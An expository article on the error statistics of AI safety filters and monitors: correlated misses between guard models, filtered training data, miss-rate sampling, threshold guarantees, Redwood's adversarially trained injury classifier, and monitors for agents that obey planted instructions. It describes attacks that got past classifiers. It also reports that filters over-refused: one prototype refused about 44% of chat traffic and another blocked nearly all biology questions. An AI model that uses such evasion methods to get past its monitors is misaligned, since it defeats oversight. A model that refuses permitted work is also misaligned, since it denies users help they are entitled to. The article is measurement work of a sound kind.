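Adding a second filter helps less than it would if the two filters' errors were independent. Llama Guard 3, another guard model, also confidently missed 15 of Jev's 30 misses, where about three would be expected by chance. Together the two filters would therefore confidently pass 5.6% of the harmful answers rather than 1.2%. People later found ten harmful answers among those Jev had confidently passed during training. None of the language models that Lee and colleagues tried as a second judge caught more than one of the ten.

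Image generators also exploit mistakes that several scoring models share. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator using scores for how attractive its images were and how well they matched the prompt. The generator learned to produce distorted objects and extra limbs, even when the researchers combined the two kinds of score. They also tested a popular preference model on 202 pairs of one clean and one distorted image, and it scored the clean image higher in only 108. A new scorer that they built from about 200 labelled images got 161 pairs right, and adding it to the training made the generator's images more realistic. Distorted limbs aren't a safety problem, but the result suggests that a few hundred labels can help a lot if they target the mistake the generator is exploiting.

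### When a filter cleans the training data

When a filter screens training data, its false blocks change what the generator learns. After OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of DALL·E 2's training data, the word "woman" appeared 14% less often in the captions and "man" 6% less often.

If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to 47.8% of their combined total. The effect on particular prompts could be far larger. OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the unfiltered data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version drew more men than women, and the second drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often and that the filters had biases of their own, but it didn't test these explanations.

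OpenAI then gave more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had disproportionately removed. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset with equal numbers of each. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance.

To find the weights for real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, such images are about four times as common there as in the filtered one (0.8/0.2), so the image gets a weight of 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories and not the filters' exact rule. With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values. But weighting can't restore a kind of image that the filters removed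 completely.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made the broad filters for sexual and violent images less strict and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. It reports that loosening the broad filters left more training data and reduced the bias against images of women, but gives no figures for the bias. Another classifier checks the finished images. If it detects a sexual image, the system generates a new one, using the same classifier to steer away from sexual content. If the classifier misses a sexual image, the system neither replaces it nor applies the steering.

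### From unsafe training images to unsafe outputs

To measure how much a training-data filter's misses matter, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same generator on about eight million images, changing only the share that the image classifier LlavaGuard had marked unsafe.

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The whole effect came from the adversarial prompts, which made up 90% of the test. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe whatever the training data contained. The first two rows averaged 17.7% and 21.8% over five training runs, so chance differences between runs don't explain the gap.

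The rate of unsafe outputs depended on the proportion of unsafe images in the training set, not their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million instead of eight million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The formula for delivered outputs also gives the unsafe share of a filtered training set. A filter that discards many safe images raises that share, which can undo some of the benefit of removing unsafe images.

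Even a small number of misses seems to matter. On a smaller set of prompts, 15.6% of outputs were unsafe when none of the training images were unsafe, 18.4% when 0.6% were, and 20.0% when 1.2% were. Starting from 1.2%, a filter that missed half of the unsafe images would therefore have reduced unsafe outputs by only 1.6 points, compared with 4.4 points for a filter that missed none. Each output percentage has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the exact sizes of these reductions are uncertain.

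Better filtering alone wouldn't solve the problem. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the generator's outputs were still unsafe. They suggest that the generator can combine things it learned from safe images into unsafe ones. Further training on about 3,000 attractive images, which all four classifiers had rated safe, raised the cleanest model's rate of unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 25.3%.

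The four classifiers flagged very different shares of the original training images: 1.2% for LlavaGuard, 1.7% for ShieldGemma, 2.4% for Stable Diffusion's safety checker and 12.8% for the image version of Llama Guard 3. A developer would therefore delete anywhere from 96,000 images to about a million, depending on the filter. Llama Guard 3 flagged more training images than LlavaGuard but fewer of the cleanest model's outputs (9.2% compared with 16.6%), so it wasn't simply stricter. All four flagged fewer outputs from the model trained on no unsafe images than from the models trained on 1.2% or 5% unsafe images. The finding that unsafe training images lead to more unsafe outputs is therefore well supported, but the absolute rates depend heavily on the classifier.

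### When one filter labels data for the next

Developers often use one filter's output as training labels for another. For DALL·E 3's classifier of sexual images, OpenAI first ran a text filter on users' prompts and gave each image the label of its prompt. Many labels were wrong, because an unsafe prompt can still produce a safe image. After people had checked 1,024 images to find a good cut-off, OpenAI relabelled the images with a Microsoft filter that classified the images themselves. The classifier's false-block rate fell from 16.9% to 9.6% on one test, and its recall rose from 83.0% to 89.8% on another.

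In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) trained a small probe to reproduce the combined scores of two existing image filters, then trained a controller to steer an image generator towards lower probe scores. If both filters miss some kind of unsafe image, the probe will probably miss it too, and training won't teach the controller to avoid it.

A filter trained on another filter's labels doesn't necessarily do worse than the one that supplied them. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts and trained much smaller filters on those labels. One of the small filters wrongly flagged 3.8% of 600 harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard 3, a difference of about six prompts that could be chance. Llama Guard 3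 remained ahead on the cleanest test set.

The comparison was possible because the test labels didn't come from Llama Guard 3. If they had, a small filter that copied all of Llama Guard 3's mistakes would have scored 100%.

Relabeling data with models can also remove errors. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes a gain of 0.5 to 1.1 F1 points to a step of this kind, which filtered out noisy labels.

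*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies what happens when models repeatedly learn from their own labels. Suppose a filter's training data includes 3,000 similar requests, a third of them labelled unsafe. The filter scores these requests at about 0.33 and, with a cut-off of 0.5, labels all new ones safe. If the developer adds 9,000 of the filter's labels and 1,000 human ones, only about 10% of the enlarged set is labelled unsafe. A filter trained on that set scores the requests at 0.10, so an operator who blocks everything above 0.2 will start to let them through.

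Labelling a random third of the new requests unsafe would have kept the proportion stable, though many individual labels would be wrong. Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. If each round adds h human labels and k model labels, and training adds a bias of at most δ to whatever is in the data, the total never exceeds

δ(h + k) / h

With 1,000 human labels and 9,000 model labels per round, the limit is ten times δ, no matter how many rounds there are. Without human labels, the formula gives no limit.

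In their experiments, the bias stayed stable in an image classifier, but gender bias grew in a system that labels people's roles in photos, and toxicity grew in a text generator. None of these systems was a safety filter, so the claim that safety filters would drift in the same way over several generations is an inference from the theory and these other systems.

### Reviewing only what the filter blocks

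Human review can add new labels for retraining, but many operators review mainly blocked items. In the earlier example with a million outputs, reviewers who check every blocked item will confirm 950 blocks and reverse 9,990. Every correction changes a label from unsafe to safe, and none applies to the 50 unsafe outputs that the filter missed. Retraining on these corrections should reduce false blocks, but it may also make the filter miss more unsafe items that resemble the corrected ones.

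In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) found that Bluesky's moderation service was usually right when it labelled a post as harmful, but missed most unsafe posts. They checked 1,000 posts the service had labelled as harmful and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, they found 27 unsafe ones, of which the service had labelled only six. That is a recall of 22%, though with so few unsafe posts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 42%.

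All six had labels that the service mostly applies automatically, such as "porn". The service had caught none of the 17 posts that needed labels that human moderators apply, such as "rude" or "threat". Moderators usually see only posts that someone has reported or software has flagged, so their work has the same gap.

Random samples reveal misses, but they can require a lot of reading. In the example with a million outputs, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 delivered outputs to find one miss. Singh and colleagues also tried a more targeted search, finding the most similar unlabelled post for each of 336 images that the service had labelled. At least 36 of these posts (10.7%) were unsafe, compared with 2.1% of the random posts. Of the 36, 22 had image classifier scores below Bluesky's threshold, and the other 14 had high scores only in categories that Bluesky's rules ignored.

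## How many labels does it take to show that a filter works?

A filter can learn from a few dozen unsafe examples, but showing that it rarely misses anything can take thousands. A good filter makes few mistakes, so nearly every label in a test confirms a correct decision, and it takes many labels to estimate how rare the mistakes are.

### The rule of three

Suppose a filter misses a share m of unsafe items. The probability that it catches all of n random unsafe items is (1 − m)^n. If a developer runs this test and sees no misses, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any m that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The limit is the m for which

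(1 − m)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − m) ≈ −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Catching all of 300 unsafe items shows that the miss rate is below 1%, and catching all of 3,000 shows that it is below 0.1%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same rule to software, where showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

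Every miss makes the test longer. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how much longer for the control software of a simulated robot, with a looser limit of 5% and 90% confidence. The last column shows the results of the same method for a 1% limit and 95% confidence.

| Failures in the test | Items needed to show a rate below 5% (90% confidence) | Items needed to show a rate below 1% (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
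| 0 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 628 |
| 3 | 132 | 773 |

A filter also needs a true miss rate well below the limit to pass reliably. If the rate is 0.5%, the filter catches all 300 unsafe items only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it catches them all 74% of the time.

The rule assumes that the items are chosen at random and independently of each other. Fifty rewordings of one bomb request count for little more than one item, because a filter that catches one will probably catch them all.

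Finding the unsafe items is usually most of the work. Markov and colleagues saw self-harm in 0.04% of prompts. At that rate, collecting 300 examples by random sampling means reading about 750,000 prompts, which would take one person about a year of full-time work at ten seconds per prompt. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take ten times as long. False-block rates take much less work to test, since almost every random item is safe.

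Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that they needed to label thousands of images to evaluate classifiers trained on tens of labels. For the watermarks alone, they labelled five batches of 500 generated images for each version of the method, or 10,000 images for the four versions. The best version left 19 watermarks in 2,500 images, or 0.76%. With so few watermarks, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.2%.

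### Sampling by score

Developers can use fewer labels by choosing what to label based on the filter's scores. In stratified sampling, they divide the traffic into bands by score, label a random sample from each band and weight each band's results by its share of the traffic.

In the earlier example, a filter handles a million outputs, blocks 950 unsafe ones and delivers another 50. Suppose that 40 of those 50 score just below the threshold and the developer can label only 20,000 outputs.

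| Band of delivered outputs | Outputs | Unsafe outputs | Labelled | Unsafe outputs found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Low scores | 979,060 | 10 | 15,000 | 0.15 |

A simple random sample of the same size would find about one instead of 20. But the estimate is still usually too low, because about 86% of the time the developer finds no unsafe outputs in the low-scoring band and estimates around 40 misses instead of 50. Otherwise they usually find one, which counts as 65 because they labelled only one in 65 outputs in that band. This makes the estimate right on average. If the developer skips the band altogether, the estimate is too low every time.

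The upper bound is also much less impressive than the estimate. By the rule of three, even if none of 15,000 labeled low-scoring outputs is unsafe, up to 0.02% of all low-scoring outputs, or 196, could be. The miss rate could then be as high as 20%, even if the count of 40 for the other band were exact. Stratification reduces the number of labels needed to count near misses, but confident misses still take many labels to count.

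Importance sampling gives each item its own chance of selection instead of using the bands. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes Pinterest's system, in which a post's chance is proportional to its views times its risk score raised to a power. A small constant keeps every post's chance above zero. Using the risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone.

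The power determines how strongly the sampling favours high scores. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising it from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. With a power of 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with a power of 1, because violating posts with low scores then rarely enter the sample and each one that does counts for a huge number of posts.

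A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When the Pinterest researchers deliberately made the scores less informative, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, while the intervals became up to 63% wider. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) describes a method that also updates each item's chance of selection as labels come in, for problems with as few as one positive per million items.

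### Letting a model label most of the test

Another way to use fewer human labels is to have a language model label a large sample, then use a small human-labelled sample to correct the model's estimate. Suppose the model marks 10% of 100,000 outputs unsafe. People then label a random 1,000 of the 100,000 and mark 92 unsafe, while the model marked 102 of the same 1,000. The model's figure was one percentage point too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 9%.

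*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that such estimates, known as prediction-powered inference, are right on average however inaccurate the model is. Their precision depends on how often the model and the people disagree. Take a model that catches 90% of unsafe items and wrongly marks 0.1% of safe ones, and assume its labels cost nothing. The paper's formula gives these results:

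- If 10% of items are unsafe, the combined method needs only about an eighth as many human labels as a purely human test of the same precision.
- If 0.1% are unsafe, it needs slightly more human labels than the purely human test. The model makes about 1.1 mistakes per 1,000 items, so correcting them is as hard as counting the unsafe items directly.

The method is therefore most useful where unsafe items are fairly common, such as among high-scoring outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that using a model's labels works better than a purely human test only at some base rates, and that the range of those rates depends on the model's accuracy.

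The correction also fails if the human-labelled items aren't typical of the rest. If people label last month's outputs and the model has since become worse at recognising a new kind of request, the correction will be too small.

### When the test labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose people label 100,000 random outputs, of which 100 are unsafe. The labelers catch 90 of the unsafe outputs and wrongly mark 0.1% of the safe ones, or about 100, as unsafe, so only 90 of the roughly 190 outputs marked unsafe are unsafe.

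A perfect filter would pass the 100 safe outputs wrongly labelled unsafe, and the test would count each of them as a miss, giving a measured miss rate of 53%. A filter that made the same mistakes as the labellers would get a perfect score, although it would actually miss 10% of unsafe outputs. This can easily happen if the filter learned from labels from the same people.

If developers know the error rates, they can correct the result. Let u be the share of items marked unsafe that really are unsafe, m the filter's true miss rate and f its false-block rate. The filter passes a share m of the correctly marked items and a share 1 − f of the wrongly marked ones, so the measured miss rate is

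M = u · m + (1 − u)(1 − f)

Solving for the true miss rate gives

m = (M − (1 − u)(1 − f)) / u

For the perfect filter, u is 90/190, f is 0 and M is 100/190, so m comes out as 0. But the formula assumes that the filter and the labellers make their mistakes independently, so it gives a negative miss rate for the filter that copied the labellers' mistakes.

The correction is also sensitive to errors in u. A filter that misses 5% of unsafe outputs and blocks 1% of safe ones would have a measured miss rate of 54.5%. If the developer takes u to be 50% instead of 47%, the corrected miss rate is 9.9%, almost twice the true figure. Even with the right u, the corrected rate from 190 items has a standard error of more than seven percentage points.

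The formula that turns a noisy score back into a true probability, (q − b) / (1 − a − b), also corrects base rates. In that use it is called the Rogan–Gladen correction. Here q is the measured rate, a is the share of unsafe items that labellers miss, and b is the share of safe items that they wrongly mark as unsafe. In the example, labellers mark 0.19% of outputs unsafe, and the formula gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. If the developer thinks b is 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the formula gives 0.04%.

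Pinterest normally publishes uncorrected figures. It applies the correction only when labelling errors are large enough to matter, which by its rule of thumb means that b exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. A language model labels the sampled posts. When the measured rate of violations jumps, the model labels the same posts again. Experts then review the most influential of the posts marked as violations before the company accepts the change as real. They usually find that the wrongly marked posts are borderline rather than harmless.

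For a small test set, it is simpler to have experts recheck the items marked unsafe, here 190 outputs. Rechecking only the outputs where the filter and the label disagree takes less work, but it makes the filter look better than it is, because the experts never review mistakes that the filter shares with the labellers.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Developers can also use labelled examples to choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. One such method, conformal risk control, sets a limit on the average value of some loss, such as the miss rate. The developer collects n unsafe examples that the filter didn't learn from and counts how many of them, k, it would miss at each threshold. They then pick the highest threshold for which

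(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted miss rate. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the filter misses the next unsafe item. With α = 1%, 99 examples are enough if the filter catches all of them. With 300 examples, it may miss two.

This takes fewer labels than the rule of three because the guarantee is weaker. It limits the miss rate only on average over all the sets of examples the developer might have collected. With 99 examples and a threshold just low enough to catch them all, there is still a 37% chance (0.99^99) that the true miss rate is above 1%.

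*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a stricter method to limit false alarms. It sorts the scores of m safe examples and sets the threshold at one of the highest, chosen so that the false-alarm rate stays within a limit α with 95% confidence. If the threshold is the highest score, the chance that the true rate exceeds α is (1 − α)^m. Keeping this chance below 5% takes at least 59 safe examples for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit. One of Gao's four experiments had only 23 independent safe examples, too few to meet either limit with 95% confidence, so the monitor raised no alarms.

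Both guarantees assume that future traffic resembles the calibration examples. Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an AI agent reads a document or message containing a planted instruction. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction. Gao calibrated it on 100 safe cases for a false alarm rate of at most 10%. On new cases built around different user tasks, the rate was 18.7% for one version and 20.0% for another. If the two sets of cases had come from the same source, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been 0.2%. The traffic of a public chatbot can change much more, especially if users are looking for requests that get past the filter.

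A guarantee for all traffic together may not hold for each part of it. At the 5% setting, one AgentDojo monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of all safe cases but in 14.3% of those involving the messaging program Slack.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one item. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of safe messages, and its errors are independent, a conversation with 10 safe messages has a 40% chance of at least one wrong block. With 20 safe messages, the chance is 64%. A developer who wants to limit the share of interrupted conversations has to calibrate on whole conversations, which takes many more messages.

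### A high AUROC and few alarms

None of these guarantees ensures that the filter is useful. A threshold that keeps false blocks below 5% may be so high that the filter catches very little, and AUROC can't reveal this. Imagine two filters:

- The first scores 95% of unsafe items above every safe item and the other 5% below every safe item.
- The second scores every unsafe item above 95% of safe items but below the other 5%.

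Two filters can have the same AUROC of 0.95 even though one can catch 95% of unsafe items without blocking anything safe and the other catches nothing until it blocks 5% of safe items.

Gao's results show how large the gap can be with real monitors. The table gives detection rates at thresholds calibrated for at most 5% and 10% false alarms, with the false-alarm rates on the test data in brackets. The first two monitors combined a probe with information from the text, and the third used only a probe.

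| What the monitor had to detect | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Requests that a model would refuse | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Agents about to follow a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 11% (0%) |

The 64% is better than it looks, because the monitor raised false alarms on only 0.7% of safe requests. Gao had 69 safe examples for calibration, so the threshold had to be at the highest score among them. With several hundred, a lower threshold could have met the same guarantee and probably caught more harmful requests. The result is still much weaker than an AUROC of 0.957 suggests. LeanGuard similarly had a good F1 but caught only 45% of harmful items at a false-block rate of 1%.

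The last monitor caught none of 38 cases at the 5% setting, partly because the AUROC compares single attempts by the agent, while each case contained ten. One high-scoring safe attempt was enough for a false alarm, so the threshold had to exceed almost every safe attempt's score. The experiment is weak evidence of how other monitors would do, because it used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and had slightly fewer unsafe cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set.

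The filter with the best AUROC can be the wrong one to choose. When Gao retrained the refusal probe to focus on low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results by then and treats this as exploratory. A version retrained for the 5% setting caught fewer refusals than the original.

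### Redwood's story filter

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to build a filter that almost never failed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe a language model that continued fan fiction by one sentence and a classifier meant to block any continuation that introduced an injury. They chose injuries because people without special training could recognise them.

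The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets. Then, over three rounds, contractors tried to fool it by writing descriptions of injuries that it scored as safe, and the researchers retrained it on the successful attempts. In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased earlier attacks, and in the third, a tool suggested word changes that would lower the classifier's score.

The researchers set a strict threshold, blocking any continuation with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%. The final classifier blocked 24.5% of harmless snippets. This was acceptable because the generator could try again, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

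To measure the miss rate, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new snippets and had two people label each one, with a third settling disagreements. The test took about 200,000 labels, while most of the training snippets had only one label each. The new snippets contained 2,447 injuries. The original classifier missed two of them, and the classifiers from the three rounds missed three, two and two, so every version had a miss rate of about 0.1%.

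The test was far too small to show whether the extra training had helped. With two misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.26%. An 80% chance of detecting a halving of the original miss rate would require roughly 58,000 snippets with injuries, which would mean drawing about 2.4 million snippets at random. Ziegler and colleagues call random sampling very expensive for such reliable classifiers.

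Label noise was another obstacle. The first two labellers disagreed on 391 snippets, over a hundred times the number of misses, so a few wrong decisions by the third labeller could have changed the result completely. The four versions missed four different snippets between them, only one of which the researchers considered clearly injurious. In another, a character only says that someone "didn't look so good" the last time they met. Labellers of the training data could answer "unsure", but a misunderstanding with the contractor left that option out of the test.

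Ziegler and colleagues also measured how long contractors needed to find a snippet that fooled the classifier. The average rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one when contractors used the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes when they didn't. These measurements could show an improvement that random sampling couldn't.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains why a deliberate attack can be informative. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to get the same evidence, if an unsafe system fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%. But an attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of system provides no evidence, and developers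 rarely know these success rates. Attacks on Redwood's classifier kept succeeding, but they took longer.

Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), later reported in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its goal, a system that never produced an injury as far as the team could tell. The extra training hadn't lowered the failure rate on random snippets, and he regretted the positive tone of Redwood's first announcement. After the paper came out, a colleague took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

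dmz suspects that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. Most of those attacks described borderline injuries, because the contractors' task was to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text. The longer search times may therefore show mainly that the classifier had become better at resisting one group of people using one tool.

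## When filters have failed in use, were the labels to blame?

Tests can show how often a filter fails, but they rarely show why. The filter may have had too few labels, wrong labels, or labels for texts unlike the ones it sees in use. The fault may also lie outside the labels, in the threshold, in a policy that didn't cover the case, or in the software around the classifier. The most convincing diagnoses come from developers who changed one of these things and measured whether the failure went away. Outsiders usually see only the filter's outputs, and several causes can produce the same output.

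### Correct labels in the wrong mix

The best-documented errors are those Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's moderation filter in 2022. One was a false alarm over the phrase "all immigrants". Of the 21 training examples containing the phrase, 17 were hateful, but the examples the researchers print are labelled correctly. One that calls for the death of all immigrants is marked hateful, and one warning that such threats lead to jail is marked safe.

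The small number of examples wasn't the main problem either. A filter that learned only how often the phrase is hateful would score it 17/21, or 0.81. Ten times as many examples in the same proportions would give the same score, but adding 149 safe examples to the original 21 would lower it to 0.10. A real filter also uses the surrounding words, which is why the error showed up when the phrase appeared alone. Markov and colleagues say only that this explanation is possible, and they don't report retraining the filter with a better balance of examples for this phrase.

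The researchers tested a remedy for a similar error in earlier versions of the filter, which flagged "black women" as hateful with high confidence. They wrote sentence templates that tended to get hateful scores, such as "[subject] is selfish", and filled in either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. They labeled the sentences about people hateful and those about objects safe, so neither an insult nor the word "black" predicted the label on its own.

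Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the area under the precision–recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. But when training also adapted the filter to unlabelled production text, the same examples lowered the area slightly, from 0.491 to 0.476. Some bias also remained. The word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score, and "her" could raise its sexual score.

To find such phrases systematically, Markov and colleagues removed words from training examples one at a time until the score dropped below 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. The rest revealed mistakes, such as full stops that contributed to the score. Staff testing the filter by hand found that the "#" symbol raised hate scores, probably because many of the hateful examples came from academic datasets of short tweets.

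Like those tweets, most texts in public datasets are short and come from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter, but the texts that OpenAI's users sent were usually much longer. Markov and colleagues trained the filter on three datasets, each containing the previous one, and tested it on production traffic. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over three training runs.

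| Category | About 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | Plus 60,000 production examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The production examples helped much more than the synthetic ones, although there were fewer of them, so the size of the dataset can't explain most of the improvement. Part of the improvement may come from a larger share of unsafe texts, since OpenAI used active learning to choose production samples for labelling. Even so, the result is strong evidence that the earlier labels were unrepresentative.

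The filter also had few labels in languages other than English, which made up only about 5% of its training samples. At that share, a dataset as large as the biggest one in the table would contain about 11,000 non-English texts, spread over all those languages. Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested the filter on non-English text, because nearly all of their traffic was in English. This gap in the labels was known, but nobody had measured how many errors it caused.

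Such a gap matters more when the generator understands a language that the filter has barely seen. Leng, Chu and colleagues gave seven image generators unsafe prompts in Chinese (*When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, 2026). Two versions of Stable Diffusion produced no unsafe images, because they couldn't follow the prompts. Three newer generators built on language models could follow them, and 18% to 24% of their images were unsafe. An operator who switches to a newer generator may therefore need labels in languages that previously caused no trouble.

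### Harms outside the policy

A filter can also fail because nobody trained it to detect a particular harm. This may explain the poor results of Stable Diffusion's safety checker in a test by Leng and colleagues. Two people labelled a random sample of 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, with a kappa of 0.786, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The checker matched the resulting labels on 59.0% of the images, compared with 73.5% for Unsafe Diffusion, a research classifier, and 89.2% for Moderation API, a newer service.

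With 400 images, differences this large can't be chance. But overall agreement doesn't distinguish misses from false blocks. If 41% of the images were unsafe, a checker that passed every image would also have scored 59%.

The definition of "unsafe" may account for much of the disagreement. Leng and colleagues included sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images. If a checker is designed only to detect sexual images, this test counts every violent image it passes as a mistake. Most of the images also came from a different kind of generator than Stable Diffusion, so the checker may have had trouble with unfamiliar pictures. Separate results for each category and each generator would help tell these explanations apart.

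The evidence for a gap in the policy is better for some text filters. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 official policies from fields such as finance, law and education, and extracted over 1,000 rules from them. They had language models write texts that broke the rules and similar texts that didn't, and tested 19 filters on both. The table shows the share of violations that five of the filters caught. GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

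| Filter | Social media messages | Finance | Law | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text moderation | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Azure Content Safety | 12.7% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 65.8% | 3.4% |
| WildGuard | 85.1% | 77.1% | 63.8% | 90.2% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 81.6% | 86.0% | 74.3% | 87.8% |

A filter that had learned a topic badly would probably still catch a few violations, so catching none suggests that the filter wasn't built to detect them. For example, the eight categories Markov and colleagues describe for OpenAI's filter include nothing like insider trading or forged evidence. Other filters caught most of the violations, so they were recognisable.

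A gap in the policy can't explain all the misses, because OpenAI's service also caught only 7.1% of the violations in social media messages. The social media rules cover harms that the service is meant to detect, such as the sexual exploitation of children. A high threshold could be one reason, since Kang and colleagues found that filters often err towards missing violations. Wrong test labels could be another, because each text was labelled according to the instructions given to the model that wrote it, and this method produced noisy labels at OpenAI.

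Coverage can also shrink when a developer updates a filter. Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2% of the GDPR violations, the larger version of Llama Guard 3 caught 24.5%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 3.4%. Over the same three versions, the share of violations caught in social media messages rose from 36.3% to 54.8%. An operator who tested only the social media messages would have seen steady improvement.

### Filters that blocked too much

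Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers had the opposite problem. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, presumably almost all of it harmless.

The researchers attribute this to the classifier's design and thresholds, because they had prioritized catching attacks. In the next version, they greatly expanded the list of permitted topics from which a model wrote harmless training examples, varied the examples in more ways, and reset the thresholds. This time they first set limits on false blocks, allowing an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer chatbot conversations, for example, and then caught as many attacks as they could within those limits.

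With rules for the same four kinds of weapon, the new version refused about 1.74% of traffic, roughly a twenty-fifth as much as the earlier version. A version that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The later system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of traffic.

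These results show that over-blocking could be fixed, but not how much each change contributed. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted topics essential for avoiding unnecessary refusals, which suggests that a shortage of varied safe examples was part of the problem. The thresholds probably mattered a great deal too. The researchers also switched to a smaller base model, which is unlikely to have helped, since larger models generally did better in their experiments.

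The same prototype had a failure that had nothing to do with learning. In one test, a participant appeared to have got around the filter completely. The classifier had in fact flagged the text correctly, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the participant after the flag. Better labels would have made no difference. Someone who looked only at the output would probably have counted it as a miss and might have added it to the training data. (Some failures do come from deliberate evasion, which Cunningham and colleagues made harder by having a classifier read each answer together with the question.)

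Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions in 2026 because Anthropic had deliberately made its filters cautious. The launch announcement warned that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. Anthropic gave this explanation before users could complain, which makes it more credible than one offered afterwards.

Outside tests support this account. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Vals AI, a testing company, got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, saw the system switch to a weaker model on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic's own figure was under 5% of sessions. These figures are consistent because a filter that blocks a whole subject triggers more often when more of the traffic is about that subject.

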